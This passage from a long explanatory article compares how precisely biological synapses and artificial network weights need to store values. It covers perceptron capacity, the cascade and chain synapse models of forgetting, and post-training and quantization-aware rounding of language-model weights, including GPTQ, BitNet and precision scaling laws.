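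Mathematicians have proved less than the experiments suggest. According to Gong and Li, others have proved that when there are few patterns per weight, a large connected cluster of solutions exists and an efficient algorithm finds solutions in it. Their own theorem implies that any such cluster contains only a tiny fraction of all solutions. Nobody has proved that algorithms must fail where the clusters disappear.

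### Could a brain learn this way?

A synapse can respond only to signals that reach it, so a brain can't search through whole sets of weights and pick the best. If every solution were isolated, coarse synapses could in principle hold many memories that no realistic learning process could put there. Dense clusters of solutions remove this obstacle, at least for the perceptron's task. They also offer some protection against drift, because a few of the neuron's weights can often change without making its outputs wrong.

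Baldassi and colleagues consider two of the algorithms, SBPI and CP+R, reasonably biologically plausible. Both use simple local rules, handle one pattern at a time and need only a limited set of discrete values.

However, SBPI needs more than one bit per synapse while it learns. Each synapse has a hidden integer that the algorithm moves up or down, and the integer's sign determines whether the weight is +1 or −1. If the integer can take 16 values, the synapse stores 4 bits to learn a one-bit weight. The hidden integer resembles the master weights that engineers keep during quantization-aware training. A brain using a rule like this would need hidden synaptic state, which measurements of spine size could miss.

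The algorithms also require the correct output for each pattern, and they usually process the patterns many times. A brain that must store an event after a single experience has a different problem, because each new memory can overwrite old ones.

### Information in the pattern of connections

A weight of zero can mean that two cells have no synapse between them. Brunel (2016), in *Is cortical connectivity optimized for storing information?*, calculated which excitatory connections would let a network store the most patterns of activity while tolerating some noise. In these networks, a large fraction of the possible connections had zero weight. Pairs of cells connected in both directions were more common than in a random network, and their synapses were stronger on average.

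Brunel found these features in data from the cortex. This is consistent with a cortex that stores as much as it can, but many learning rules, including inefficient ones, might also produce strong two-way connections between cells that often fire together.

Entropy gives an upper limit on how much information the choice of connections could hold. If a fraction p of possible connections exists, and each is independent of the others, the entropy per possible connection is

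H = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

Dividing by p gives the number of bits per existing synapse.

| Share of possible connections that exist | Bits per possible connection | Bits per existing synapse |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 4.7 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 8.1 |

When one in ten possible connections exists, the wiring could hold 4.7 bits per synapse, which happens to equal the best-known estimate for synapse size in CA1. A computer that stored only the existing connections would need a similar number of bits to record where each one is, in addition to the bits for its strength.

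How much of this information a brain can use depends on how freely it can rewire itself. Knoblauch and colleagues studied a model in which a binary synapse switches on if the two cells it connects are active together in any stored pattern. Changes in strength alone can store at most about 0.69 bits per synapse. If the network then removes the synapses that stayed off and forms new ones elsewhere, the total can rise well above 1 bit per remaining synapse, because each synapse's location also carries information. Learning is slower with rewiring, because new synapses appear at random places and the network has to replay its memories repeatedly to keep the useful ones.

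*Cellular computation and cognition* roughly estimates that wiring in the human cortex could store 100 billion bits if each of 10 billion neurons could make or break a connection with each of 10 others. The article calls this a formidable memory store, but one bit in each of the brain's 100 trillion or more synapses would be at least 1,000 times as much. For wiring to rival that, each neuron would need to be able to make or break connections with thousands of others.

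### Information held jointly by many synapses

Fan and Mysore found that information grows roughly as the number of synapses to the power of 1.1 in a network that stores patterns by a simple rule. The weight between two cells is the sum, over all patterns, of the product of the cells' activities, so every pattern changes every weight. When the network stored twice as many patterns, a group of synapses held about half as much information about each one.

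The evidence that synapses hold more information as a group than separately is weaker than the exponent of 1.1 suggests. In the two main sets of simulations, Fan and Mysore measured exponents of 1.07 and 1.05 before rounding. At those values, 16 synapses would hold 18 or 19 times as much as one, rather than the 21 times that an exponent of 1.1 gives. Both confidence intervals also include 1, the value at which grouping adds nothing. A separate analysis of 20,000 simulated cases gives better support, since the information per synapse rose significantly with group size.

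The simulations covered groups of at most 20 synapses, and Fan and Mysore expect the gain to level off in larger groups. The simulated weights were also continuous, so the results don't show whether rounding would destroy the joint information.

The perceptron's capacity already includes joint information, so adding joint information to it would count it twice. A perceptron's output depends on all its weights together, and its capacity is the total information stored in them divided by the number of weights.

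Even the joint total of information in a network's weights is only an upper limit on what the activity of its cells can retrieve, and the retrievable amount may be much lower. From the exponent of 1.1, Fan and Mysore estimate that the weights of a network with d cells can hold a number of patterns proportional to d^1.2. In the Hopfield network, a standard memory model that uses the same kind of learning rule, the cells can retrieve only about 0.14·d patterns.

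## Mathematical models: keeping old memories with coarse synapses

The perceptron's capacity applies to a fixed set of patterns. Amit and Fusi (1994) showed in *Learning in Neural Networks with Material Synapses* that synapses with few levels do much worse when learning never stops, because new memories overwrite old ones.

In *Memory capacity of neural network models*, Fusi (2021) traces the discovery to a project led by Amit to build a memory network on an electronic chip. New memories overwrote old ones so quickly that the chip could store almost nothing. This problem did not arise in earlier theories because their weights could grow without limit. In a Hopfield network, each memory's contribution to the weights is permanent. Storing more memories makes them all harder to detect, but it affects old and new ones equally.

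### How quickly new memories erase old ones

Suppose N synapses can each be weak (−1) or strong (+1). Each memory has a target strength for every synapse, chosen at random with equal probability. When the memory is stored, each synapse is set to its target with probability q and otherwise stays unchanged. To test for an old memory, an observer who can see every synapse multiplies each one's current strength by its target for that memory, then averages the products. The average is 1 for a perfect match and close to 0 if the memory has left no trace.

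1. Right after storage, a fraction q of the synapses have taken on their specified strengths. The rest match only by chance, so the signal is q.
2. The next memory resets a fraction q of the synapses at random, which leaves a fraction 1 − q of the signal.
3. After t later memories, the signal is q(1 − q)^t.

Chance matches make the average fluctuate by about 1/√N, so the signal-to-noise ratio is

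q√N · (1 − q)^t

Theorists usually count a memory as lost when this ratio falls to 1. For small q, that happens after about ln(q√N) / q more memories are stored.

| Switching probability q | Initial ratio, 1 million synapses | Memories until lost, 1 million synapses | Memories until lost, 1 billion synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 9 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 44 | 76 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 230 | 570 |
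| e/√N (slowest useful rate) | 2.7 | 370 | 11,600 |

Synapses that switch readily record a memory strongly but soon lose it. The memory's lifetime grows only with the logarithm of N, so at q = 0.5, having a thousand times as many synapses extends it from 9 memories to 14. Slower learning can extend the lifetime to at most √N/e memories, when q is e/√N. But the signal then starts at only 2.7 times the noise, however many synapses there are, so even a new memory is barely detectable.

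Fusi, Drew and Abbott (2005), in *Cascade Models of Synaptically Stored Memories*, converted such lifetimes into seconds and minutes. Two cells that each fire at random twice a second produce spikes within 50 milliseconds of each other about once every five seconds, and each coincidence might change the synapse between them. At that rate, they estimate, a memory in a million synapses that switch at every opportunity would last about 30 seconds, and one in a billion synapses about a minute. The memories last that long because the opportunities come at random times, so some synapses go unchanged for a while. Even if synapses switched at the slowest useful rate, a memory in a million of them would last only half an hour. If most coincidences leave the synapse unchanged, all these times lengthen in proportion.

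Amit and Fusi found that sparse activity is one way to keep old memories. If only 1% of cells are active in each memory, and only synapses between two active cells change, each memory alters one synapse in 10,000. Two-level synapses can then store memories very efficiently, provided that depression balances potentiation. According to Fusi, the number of memories can grow almost as the square of the number of neurons, though each memory holds less information. This requires the active fraction to shrink as the network grows, which is plausible for a local circuit but not for much larger ones.

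### When extra levels help

Extra levels also slow forgetting. A synapse that moves randomly up or down one level with each memory takes roughly m² steps to cross a range of m levels. Fusi therefore puts the maximum gain in memory lifetime at a factor of m², but the lifetime still grows only as the logarithm of N.

For example, synapses might have 26 levels and move one level with every memory. By the test above, a memory then lasts through about 640 later ones with a million synapses and about 1,100 with a billion. With a million synapses, this is better than the best two-level synapses, but with a billion it is about a tenth of what slow two-level synapses achieve. Fusi and colleagues found that even a small imbalance between potentiation and depression removes much of the gain from the extra levels.

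Learning rules are hard to compare when one gives stronger memories and another gives longer-lasting ones. Barrett and van Rossum combined strength and duration into a single measure, based on how well their model neuron distinguishes learned patterns from new ones. A learned pattern contributes almost one bit if its signal is far above the noise, and almost nothing if its signal is much weaker than the noise. They added up these contributions and, for synapses with up to eight levels, searched by computer for the transition probabilities that maximised the total.

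They found two regimes:

| | Few synapses per neuron | Many synapses per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Total capacity | Grows in proportion to the number of synapses | Grows as its square root |
| Effect of extra levels | Almost none | Capacity grows in proportion to the number of levels, then saturates |
| Best two-level rule | Switch readily | Switch rarely, and more rarely the more synapses there are |

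In the first regime, two-level synapses store up to 0.115 bits each, about the same as continuous weights of unlimited size. The rule that achieves this has little practical use because every synapse switches with each new pattern, so the neuron remembers only the latest one. In the second regime, quadrupling the number of synapses only doubles the total information stored. Rare switching works best in this regime because a small fraction of the synapses is enough to record each pattern.

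The number of synapses at which a neuron crosses from one regime to the other depends on how sparse the activity is. If half the inputs are active in each pattern, a neuron crosses with just a few synapses. If only 0.5% are active, a neuron with two-level synapses crosses at close to 10,000, about the number on a cell in the hippocampus. A real neuron might therefore be near the point where finer levels start to help, but nobody knows the relevant sparseness well enough to say which side of that point it is on.

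For neurons with many synapses and half their inputs active, the best multilevel rule moves synapses one level at a time and leaves most of them at the top or bottom of their range. A snapshot would show mainly two strengths, even though the rarely occupied levels between them increase capacity. This is another reason the scarcity of intermediate strengths in hippocampal recordings does not settle how many levels a synapse has. For two-level synapses with sparse activity and few synapses per neuron, the best rule leaves 67% of them in the low state, not far from the 79% that O'Connor and colleagues inferred.

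### The cascade model

Synapses that change quickly record memories well, but slower ones keep them better. Fusi and colleagues designed a synapse that can change quickly or slowly, depending on its history. It has two strengths, weak and strong, each with a series of n hidden states. The synapse changes easily in state 1, and each deeper state halves the probability of change, apart from an adjustment to the last state.

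1. When activity calls for strengthening, a weak synapse becomes strong with probability 1 in state 1, 1/2 in state 2, 1/4 in state 3, and so on.
2. A synapse that has just become strong starts in state 1 of the strong series, where the next call for weakening would reverse the change.
3. If activity calls for strengthening and the synapse is already strong, its strength stays the same. It may instead move one state deeper, with the same probabilities of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on.
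4. Weakening follows the same rules in the opposite direction.

A strong synapse that has reached state 4 has only a one in eight chance of weakening at the next opportunity. Researchers could not distinguish it from a strong synapse in state 1 with a microscope or an electrode. Neuroscientists call a change in how readily a synapse strengthens or weakens "metaplasticity".

When potentiation and depression are balanced, synapses spread evenly over the states. Those near the top record each new memory, and the deeper ones preserve traces of older memories. A memory's signal then falls roughly as t^(−3/4) over a long period, losing about 40% each time the memory's age doubles. The memory therefore fades more slowly as it ages, whereas in the simple two-level model the signal loses the same fraction with every new memory.

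Fusi and colleagues fitted their simulations with the formula

signal-to-noise ratio = 12√N / [5n(1 + t^(3/4))]

With a million synapses and 12 states per strength, the ratio starts at 200 and falls to 1 after about 1,200 memories. With the slowest useful two-level synapses, it starts at 2.7 and falls to 1 after about a third as many memories.

At one memory stored every five seconds, 1,200 memories take about 1.6 hours. Fusi and colleagues give much longer times, 14 hours for a million synapses and almost 60 days for a billion, but they used only the exponent from their formula. Including the formula's constant reduces the 60 days to about four. Fusi later described the decay as 1/t, which makes the lifetime grow only as the square root of N, as it does for slow two-level synapses. The cascade's main advantage is combining this lifetime with a strong initial memory.

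A population of simple synapses, some of which always change quickly and others slowly, can also forget gradually. It performs worse than the cascade model, in which repeated potentiation makes a synapse harder to weaken. The cascade model is also less affected by an imbalance between potentiation and depression than a synapse with many visible levels of strength.

However, a synapse can sometimes store more information if its extra states are visible strengths rather than hidden states. Barrett and van Rossum compared a cascade synapse with six states in total to a synapse with six visible strengths. The cascade stored more information than a two-level synapse but less than the six-strength one, except when there were few synapses, where all three did equally well. They caution that the ranking might change with more states.

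### A chain of coupled variables

When a cascade synapse switches, it goes back to state 1 and loses the record of its history. In *Computational principles of biological memory*, Benna and Fusi (2015) proposed a synapse whose hidden variables can restore its earlier strength.

In one model, a synapse is like a row of beakers connected by tubes. The liquid level in the first beaker represents the synapse's strength. Potentiation adds liquid to it and depression removes some. Liquid then flows between neighbouring beakers until their levels match. Each beaker is twice as wide as the one before, and each tube is half as wide, so the levels further along change much more slowly.

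In the equations, u₁ is the strength and u₂, u₃ and so on are hidden. With each new memory they change by

Δu₁ = input − (u₁ − u₂) / 8

Δu₂ = (u₁ − u₂) / 16 − (u₂ − u₃) / 32

and each later variable follows the same pattern with coefficients a quarter as large. The input is +1 for potentiation and −1 for depression. Suppose all levels start at 0 and one potentiation raises u₁ to 1. If nothing else happens, u₁ falls to 0.875 at the next step and u₂ rises to 0.0625. The second beaker is twice as wide, so it has gained exactly the 0.125 that the first one lost.

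Liquid flowing back from the later beakers protects old memories. After a long run of potentiations, the hidden levels are high, so when a single depression lowers the strength, the backflow soon raises it again. The same depression lasts if it follows only a short run, because the hidden levels are still low.

A single memory's signal decays as 1/√t, about as slowly as it can when the synapse's strength has a limited range. The strength is a sum of past changes, each weakened according to its age, so its variance is the sum of the squares of the weakened changes. With a 1/√t decay, these squares are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum grows only as the logarithm of time. With any slower power-law decay, the sum would grow much faster and the strength would soon reach its limits.

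As a result, the lifetime grows almost in proportion to the number of synapses, as N / log N. The table compares the models using the formulas above and Benna and Fusi's fit to their simulations, with the number of hidden states or variables chosen to suit each population.

| Memories until lost | 10,000 synapses | 1 million synapses | 1 billion synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels, q = 0.5 | 6 | 9 | 14 |
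| Two levels, slowest useful rate | 37 | 370 | 11,600 |
| Cascade | 93 | 1,200 | 68,000 |
| Chain of variables | 600 | 42,000 | 29 million |

At one event every five seconds, the chain would keep a memory for more than two days with a million synapses and more than four years with a billion. Its initial signal is about as strong as the cascade's.

The chain needs few variables because each added variable roughly quadruples the longest time it can cover. Nine are enough for a million synapses and 14 for a billion. None has to be precise. Benna and Fusi gave each variable 40 levels in their main simulations, and performance declined only gradually when they tried fewer, down to 20. Slower variables can have fewer levels, and the slowest needs only two, so a molecular switch could store it. A single weight with no hidden variables could also reach a lifetime proportional to the number of synapses,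 N, but it would need on the order of √N levels, or about 1,000 for a million synapses, and its initial signal would be barely above the noise.

These lifetimes assume an observer who can inspect every synapse, but a real cell receives only the summed effect of its own synapses. N should also include only synapses that change independently of one another. For a single neuron, N is therefore at most the number of its inputs, so the column for 10,000 synapses is the most relevant. With 10,000 synapses, the chain lasts about 16 times as long as the best two-level synapse, compared with 2,500 times as long with a billion.

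Benna and Fusi also tested a perceptron that saw each random pattern only once. It could recall 0.027 patterns per synapse with at least 90% accuracy, and this ratio stayed the same as the number of synapses grew. That is far below the 0.83 patterns per weight that a perceptron with weights of ±1 can in principle store from a fixed set, though Benna and Fusi had not tuned their model for capacity.

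The model tolerates large errors in the sizes of the beakers and tubes, but it is much more sensitive to an imbalance between potentiation and depression, and to leaks. If any hidden variable drifts back to its resting level within a day, the synapse cannot keep memories for much longer than that. A real synapse would therefore need some way to keep its slow variables stable while its proteins are replaced.

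### How many bits could be hidden

A cascade with two strengths and 12 states for each has 24 states. If all are equally common, identifying a synapse's state takes log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits. Measuring its strength gives only one of those bits, and the other 3.6 are hidden.

The whole chain of variables can hold far more information than the synapse's strength alone. In one of Benna and Fusi's simulations, the number of levels decreased along a chain of 12 variables, ending at two. If the number falls evenly from 35 to 2, specifying all 12 variables takes up to 46 bits, including 5 for the strength. The true entropy is lower because the variables rarely take extreme values and neighbouring ones tend to be similar.

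The visible strength can be as coarse as one bit. Benna and Fusi simulated a version in which the rest of the network could detect only whether u₁ was positive or negative. The signal-to-noise ratio fell slightly, and memories faded at the same rate as before. Someone measuring such a synapse's strength would find two levels and miss nearly all the state that preserves its memories.

This state also has a mathematical minimum size. Lahiri and Ganguli proved in 2013, as Fusi explains, that a memory in N two-strength synapses can last no longer than roughly √N times the number of internal states per synapse. Ignoring constant factors, matching the chain's lifetime would take at least 42 states (5.4 bits) with a million synapses and about 920 (9.8 bits) with a billion. Existing models fell short of the theoretical limit, according to *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent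 plasticity for continual learning* (2024), so a practical design may need more states.

Hidden bits make memories last longer, but they are not themselves stored memories. The perceptron with chain synapses still recalled only a few patterns for every 100 synapses. Artificial networks can use hidden state in a similar way, by giving each one-bit weight a higher-precision master weight. In *Stochastic Engrams for Efficient Continual Learning* (2025), the further the master weight is from zero, the harder it is to flip the one-bit weight.

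Benna and Fusi suggest that the hidden variables could be spread across several neurons or brain areas rather than all kept inside one synapse, with fast variables in the hippocampus and slow ones in the cortex. Repeated replay of activity would carry information between them. Each synapse could then be simple, but the brain would use more synapses per memory.

### Evidence for hidden state, and how to test it

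Synapses have enough molecular machinery to hold hidden state. Fusi notes that researchers have identified more than 1,000 proteins on the receiving side of excitatory synapses, and that fewer than 10% are neurotransmitter receptors. Many of the others carry signals or regulate other proteins, but the number of proteins alone does not show that they store anything.

Experiments on how potentiation becomes permanent provide more specific evidence. According to synaptic tagging and capture, a widely used account, potentiation first leaves a temporary chemical tag at the synapse. The cell then makes new proteins, which stabilize the tagged synapses that capture them. Two synapses could therefore be equally strong while only one has a tag. Models need at least three variables per synapse to reproduce these experiments, far fewer than the chain needs for memories that last years.

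Fusi also cites O'Connor and colleagues for evidence that synapses become harder to weaken after repeated potentiation. The three potentiated synapses that resisted O'Connor's depression protocol don't establish this, because a simple switch that flips 70% of the time would give the same result. To count as hidden state, resistance has to differ between synapses that have the same strength but different histories.

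Studies of learning in mice support the same conclusion, but less directly. *A saturation hypothesis to explain both enhanced and impaired learning* examined a reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head moves, in mutant mice whose synapses weaken unusually easily. Models could account for the animals' learning if some synapses were in "stubborn" states that resist change. *Systemic pharmacological suppression of neural activity reverses learning impairment* found that suppressing brain activity before training restored learning in mice with a similar impairment. Earlier activity evidently affects later plasticity, but it could do so by raising the threshold for change, which would be hidden state, or simply by weakening synapses until they cannot weaken further.

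Human forgetting often follows a power law, as the models predict. This supports the models only weakly, because people rehearse memories and repeatedly have similar experiences, and the measured rate of forgetting varies widely between experiments.

Hidden variables might also explain some of the drift in silent tissue. In the chain model, strength keeps changing after activity stops, as the hidden levels even out. But twin synapses with the same history should have the same hidden levels and drift together. Dvorkin and Ziv estimated that more than half of the change in synapse size was specific to each twin, so hidden variables set by shared activity can explain only part of the change.

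Fusi and colleagues proposed a direct test in which some synapses are potentiated once and others repeatedly, until they stop getting stronger, before the experimenter tries to weaken them all. The cascade model predicts that each repetition makes a synapse harder to weaken, and that a synapse that does weaken becomes easy to change again. If synapses of equal strength responded identically regardless of their history, both the cascade and the chain would be wrong for those synapses.

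Benna and Fusi suggest a test specific to the chain model. The experimenter would apply at least 1,000 brief potentiation and depression protocols to one synapse in random order, and measure how closely its strength at one time correlates with its strength later. In the chain model, the correlation falls by about the same amount each time the interval doubles. A steeper fall at first would count against the chain but could still fit a cascade. The experiment is difficult because the two protocols must be evenly matched, and checking this could take as long as the experiment.

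## Experiments on artificial networks: running with few-bit weights

Engineers can test coarse weights more directly than neuroscientists can, by lowering the precision of every weight in a network and measuring how much worse it performs. Most large language models perform almost as well when engineers round their weights from 16 bits to 4 after training. At 3 bits performance usually drops noticeably, and at 2 bits or fewer engineers generally have to train the network with rounded weights for it to work well. These figures apply to running a trained network, and learning requires more precision.

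### Rounding a network after training

In post-training quantization, groups of 128 weights typically share a scale, as Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping explain in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025). Newer formats use smaller groups, so an unusually large weight reduces the precision of fewer others. In NVFP4, a 4-bit format that Nvidia's recent chips process directly, every 16 weights share an 8-bit scale, which brings the total to 4.5 bits per weight.

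Some methods also reduce the harm from outliers by rotating the weights mathematically before rounding, which spreads one large value over many weights.

The simplest method then rounds each weight to the nearest allowed value. GPTQ, one of the most widely used methods, tries instead to preserve what each layer of the network computes:

1. Run a sample of text, called calibration data, through the network and record the inputs to each layer.
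2. Round some of the layer's weights.
3. Adjust the weights that are still unrounded so that the layer's outputs on the calibration data change as little as possible.
4. Repeat until every weight is rounded.

For example, suppose the allowed values are multiples of 0.2, and a unit has weights of 0.33 and 0.53 on two inputs that are usually equal. When both inputs are 1, the correct sum is 0.86. Rounding each weight to the nearest allowed value gives 0.4 and 0.6, which add up to 1.0. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0.4, which is 0.07 too high, and lowers the second by 0.07 to compensate. The second weight is now 0.46, which rounds to 0.4, so the sum is 0.8. The error in the sum falls from 0.14 to 0.06.

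However, the second weight is now further from its original value. If the second input is active alone, the error is 0.13, compared with 0.07 for simple rounding. The calibration data therefore has to resemble the text the network will later process.

AWQ, another common method, uses calibration data to find the weights that multiply large inputs. It enlarges those weights before rounding and shrinks their inputs by the same factor, which makes the rounding error smaller relative to the weights.

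### Why 4 bits are usually enough

Large networks can do without these refinements at 4 bits. Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, simply rounded the weights of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights, to NVFP4. The model's average accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks fell from 69.9% to 69.5%. Nearly all of the drop came from one benchmark, and scores on two others rose slightly.

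The rounding did change the network's behaviour. Language models predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the rounded network's top-ranked token differed from the original's at 8 to 13% of positions. Such changes don't always show up in multiple-choice scores. They might matter more in a long calculation, where one wrong token can make everything after it wrong, but Chen and colleagues analysed only single predictions.

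Chen and colleagues found that the fact that rounding barely alters the weights explains only part of this tolerance. When they rounded a network of the same design with random weights, its weights changed by almost the same proportion as the trained network's, but by the last layer, the error in its internal signals was 5.5 times as large.

In a trained network, the layers partly cancel one another's errors. Each layer adds its output to a running total that it passes on to the next. If rounding has pushed the total slightly in one direction, the next layer's output tends to shift in the opposite direction. Removing this opposing shift from 32 of the 64 layers nearly tripled the relative error at the end of the network.

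The final step, which turns the internal signals into a score for each token, reduces the effect of the remaining error. Rounding rotated the final vector of signals by an average of 12.5 degrees. A token's score depends on the angle between this vector and the token's own vector, and that angle changed by only 0.16 degrees on average. The vectors have thousands of dimensions, so almost all of the rotation is in directions that don't affect a given token's score.

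Limiting each weight to 16 values therefore causes much larger errors in some networks than in others. How well a network tolerates coarse weights depends on what it has learned and how it is built, so a brain with 16-level synapses would not necessarily tolerate them well.

### What happens below 4 bits

Each bit removed roughly doubles the distance between allowed values. The uniform method divides the range of weights into 15 steps at 4 bits, 7 at 3 bits and 3 at 2 bits. Near the end of training, the damage from a small change to the weights grows roughly with the square of the change. Going from 4 bits to 3 should therefore multiply the damage by (15/7)², or 4.6. Going from 3 to 2 should multiply it by another (7/3)², or 5.4, so damage that is negligible at 4 bits can be severe at 2.

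Small networks can lose accuracy even at 4 bits. *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Its average score on three benchmarks fell from 55.7 to 52.2 with GPTQ and 51.2 with AWQ. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it fell from 56.8 to about 50.6. Two of the three benchmarks, including GSM8K, require the model to write out its answers, so the larger drop may be due to the type of test as well as the size of the network.

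*Attend to Your Own Thoughts* (2026) compares network sizes more directly. It introduces a method for reducing trained networks to ternary weights and tests it on models with 1.7 to 235 billion weights. Smaller networks lost more accuracy. The method needed only 4 million tokens of calibration data, though accuracy kept rising with more data.

The converted network with 1.7 billion weights reached about 90% of the average score of BitNet b1.58 2B4T, a ternary network trained on a million times as many tokens. Converting a finished network therefore takes far less training than building a ternary one from the start, but at this size it still lowered accuracy somewhat.

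### Training for 1 or 2 bits

Quantization-aware training lets a network adapt to coarse weights, because each update responds to the errors that the rounded weights produce. Once trained, the network can run without the master weights.

BitNet b1.58, developed at Microsoft, is the best-known design. It divides each weight by the average magnitude of the weights in its layer, then rounds the result to the nearest of −1, 0 and 1. The five weights in the earlier example (−1.60, −0.35, 0.07, 0.51 and 1.40) have an average magnitude of 0.786, so they become −1, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The signals between layers use 8 bits.

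*The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (2024) compared BitNet b1.58 with 16-bit networks of the same size, based on Meta's LLaMA design and trained on the same data. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

| Number of weights | 16-bit network | Ternary network |
|---|---|---|
| 700 million | 45.5% | 44.3% |
| 1.3 billion | 46.2% | 45.4% |
| 3 billion | 49.7% | 50.2% |

The ternary network matched the higher-precision network at 3 billion weights. But all of these networks were trained on only 100 billion tokens, or about 33 tokens per weight at the largest size. Modern small models are trained on far more. A network trained on so little data may not need precise weights, because it has little to store.

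BitNet b1.58 2B4T, which Ma and colleagues released in 2025, is a stronger test because they trained its 2 billion weights on 4 trillion tokens, or 2,000 tokens per weight. They had no 16-bit model with the same size and training data to compare it with. The table below includes two of the five 16-bit models they tested, the one with the highest average score and the largest one.

| | BitNet b1.58 2B4T | Qwen2.5 1.5B | MiniCPM 2B |
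|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per weight | 1.58 | 16 | 16 |
| Training tokens | 4 trillion | 18 trillion | 1.1 trillion |
| Memory, without embeddings | 0.4 GB | 2.6 GB | 4.8 GB |
| Average over all benchmarks | 54.2 | 55.2 | 42.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 58.4 | 56.8 | 4.4 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 53.2 | 60.3 | 51.8 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 33.6 | 38.4 | 34.1 |

BitNet nearly matched Qwen's average score with less than a sixth of the memory. It was further behind on the two knowledge tests, which is consistent with ternary weights storing fewer facts, but the gap could also be due to Qwen's training on more than four times as much text. MiniCPM is closer to BitNet in size, but it trained on much less data and did very badly on the mathematics test.

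*pQuant* (2026) reports a controlled comparison that is less favourable to ternary weights. BitNet networks with 1-bit and ternary weights predicted text worse (had a higher loss) than a 16-bit LLaMA-2 design at every size up to 1.3 billion weights. Adding small 8-bit components nearly closed the gap at 1.3 billion weights, which suggests that a minority of the weights need more precision than the rest.

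Networks can also start at full precision and switch to coarse weights later. In *ParetoQ*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) divided a fixed budget of 100 billion tokens between ordinary training and quantization-aware training, which uses rounded weights. A network with 125 million weights did best when it trained at full precision for about 90% of the budget and with rounded weights for the last 10%. This beat both training with rounded weights throughout and rounding only after training.

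Liu and colleagues found that networks recover much better from rounding to 3 bits than to 2. At 3 or 4 bits, networks regained nearly all their accuracy after about 10 billion tokens of further training, and their weights moved by only 10 to 20%. At 2 bits or fewer, they needed about 30 billion tokens, their weights moved by about 40%, and they never fully recovered. The researchers suggest that further training corrects the existing solution at 3 bits but has to build a new one at 2 bits. As with the perceptron, coarse weights that work may exist but not be close to the precise ones.

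Networks with the same number of levels per weight can also perform differently depending on which values those levels take, especially at low precision. A 2-bit weight can take the values −2, −1, 0 and 1, which include zero but only one positive value, or −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, which are balanced around zero but exclude it. Liu and colleagues found that balanced values worked better at 2 bits, while including zero worked slightly better at 3 and 4 bits.

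### Released models with 4-bit weights

Some developers now release large models with most of their weights already at 4 bits. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss (2025) describes two such models, the larger with about 117 billion weights. Both are mixture-of-experts models. Each layer contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small component called the router sends each token to a few of them.

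In gpt-oss, only the experts have 4-bit weights, but they contain about 98% of the larger model's weights. They use a format called MXFP4, in which 32 weights share an 8-bit scale, which makes 4.25 bits per weight. The router, the attention layers (which combine information from different tokens) and the embeddings (which convert tokens to and from internal signals) stay at 16 bits. The larger model averages about 4.5 bits per weight, so it fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

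Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking (2025) has about a trillion weights and also stores its experts as 4-bit integers, with other parts at higher precision. According to its model page, Moonshot used quantization-aware training in the final phase of development, and the published benchmark scores come from the 4-bit version.

A model's advertised number of bits usually describes most of its weights, not the whole computation. Even BitNet b1.58 2B4T keeps some parts at higher precision. Its signals have 8 bits, and the 0.4 gigabytes in the table exclude its embeddings, which cover a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens.

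### Lower precision as a smaller network

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, proposed a formula for how much precision is worth. They trained 465 language models at precisions from 3 to 16 bits, most with 30 to 220 million weights. They started from a standard scaling law, which predicts a network's loss L from its number of weights N and its number of training tokens D:

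L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

The first term shrinks as the network grows, the second shrinks with more data, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Kumar and colleagues found that training with P-bit weights has about the same effect as having fewer weights. They replaced N with an effective number:

N_eff = N · (1 − e^(n − P/γ))

In the paper's fit, γ is 2.67 and n, which the main text leaves out for simplicity, is 0.30. At 4 bits, the exponent is 0.30 − 4/2.67, or about −1.19, and e^(−1.19) is 0.30. A network with 4-bit weights therefore performs like one with 70% as many precise weights.

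Suppose a network has 100 million weights and trains on 10 billion tokens. With the fitted constants, the three terms are 0.459, 0.196 and 2.765, for a loss of 3.419. With 4-bit weights, the first term rises to 0.549 and the loss to 3.509. Using about 144 million 4-bit weights would bring the loss back to 3.419 and still take much less memory than 100 million 16-bit weights.

| Bits per weight | Effective share of weights | Weights needed to match 100 million precise ones | Memory for those weights |
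|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 56% | 179 million | 67 MB |
| 4 | 70% | 144 million | 72 MB |
| 6 | 86% | 117 million | 88 MB |
| 8 | 93% | 107 million | 107 MB |
| 16 | 99.7% | 100 million | 201 MB |

The exact numbers apply only to this design and data. Kumar and colleagues stress the general pattern, in which the first few bits matter most and later ones add little. The perceptron's capacity follows a similar pattern.

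The table covers networks that trained with rounded weights. If engineers round the weights only after training, the loss rises by an additional amount that Kumar and colleagues fitted with a second formula:

increase in loss ∝ (D^0.51 / N^0.34) · e^(−P/0.59)

Removing one bit multiplies the damage from rounding by e^(1/0.59), or about 5.4. This is close to the factor of 4.6 to 5.4 expected from the wider steps between weight values. Training on twice as much data increases the damage by 42%, and doubling the size of the network reduces it by 21%. One extra bit would offset a 28-fold increase in data.

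More training data normally lowers a network's loss, but according to this formula it also makes rounding the weights more harmful. Beyond some point, training on more data makes the rounded network worse. Kumar and colleagues saw this at low precision in their smallest networks, which had trained on the most data for their size. At 8 bits, the formula puts that point far beyond any realistic amount of data.

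They suggest that a network trained on more data packs more information into its weights, so the same disturbance destroys more of it. They also found the effect with simple rounding and AWQ, so it doesn't depend on GPTQ.

### Later tests of the scaling law

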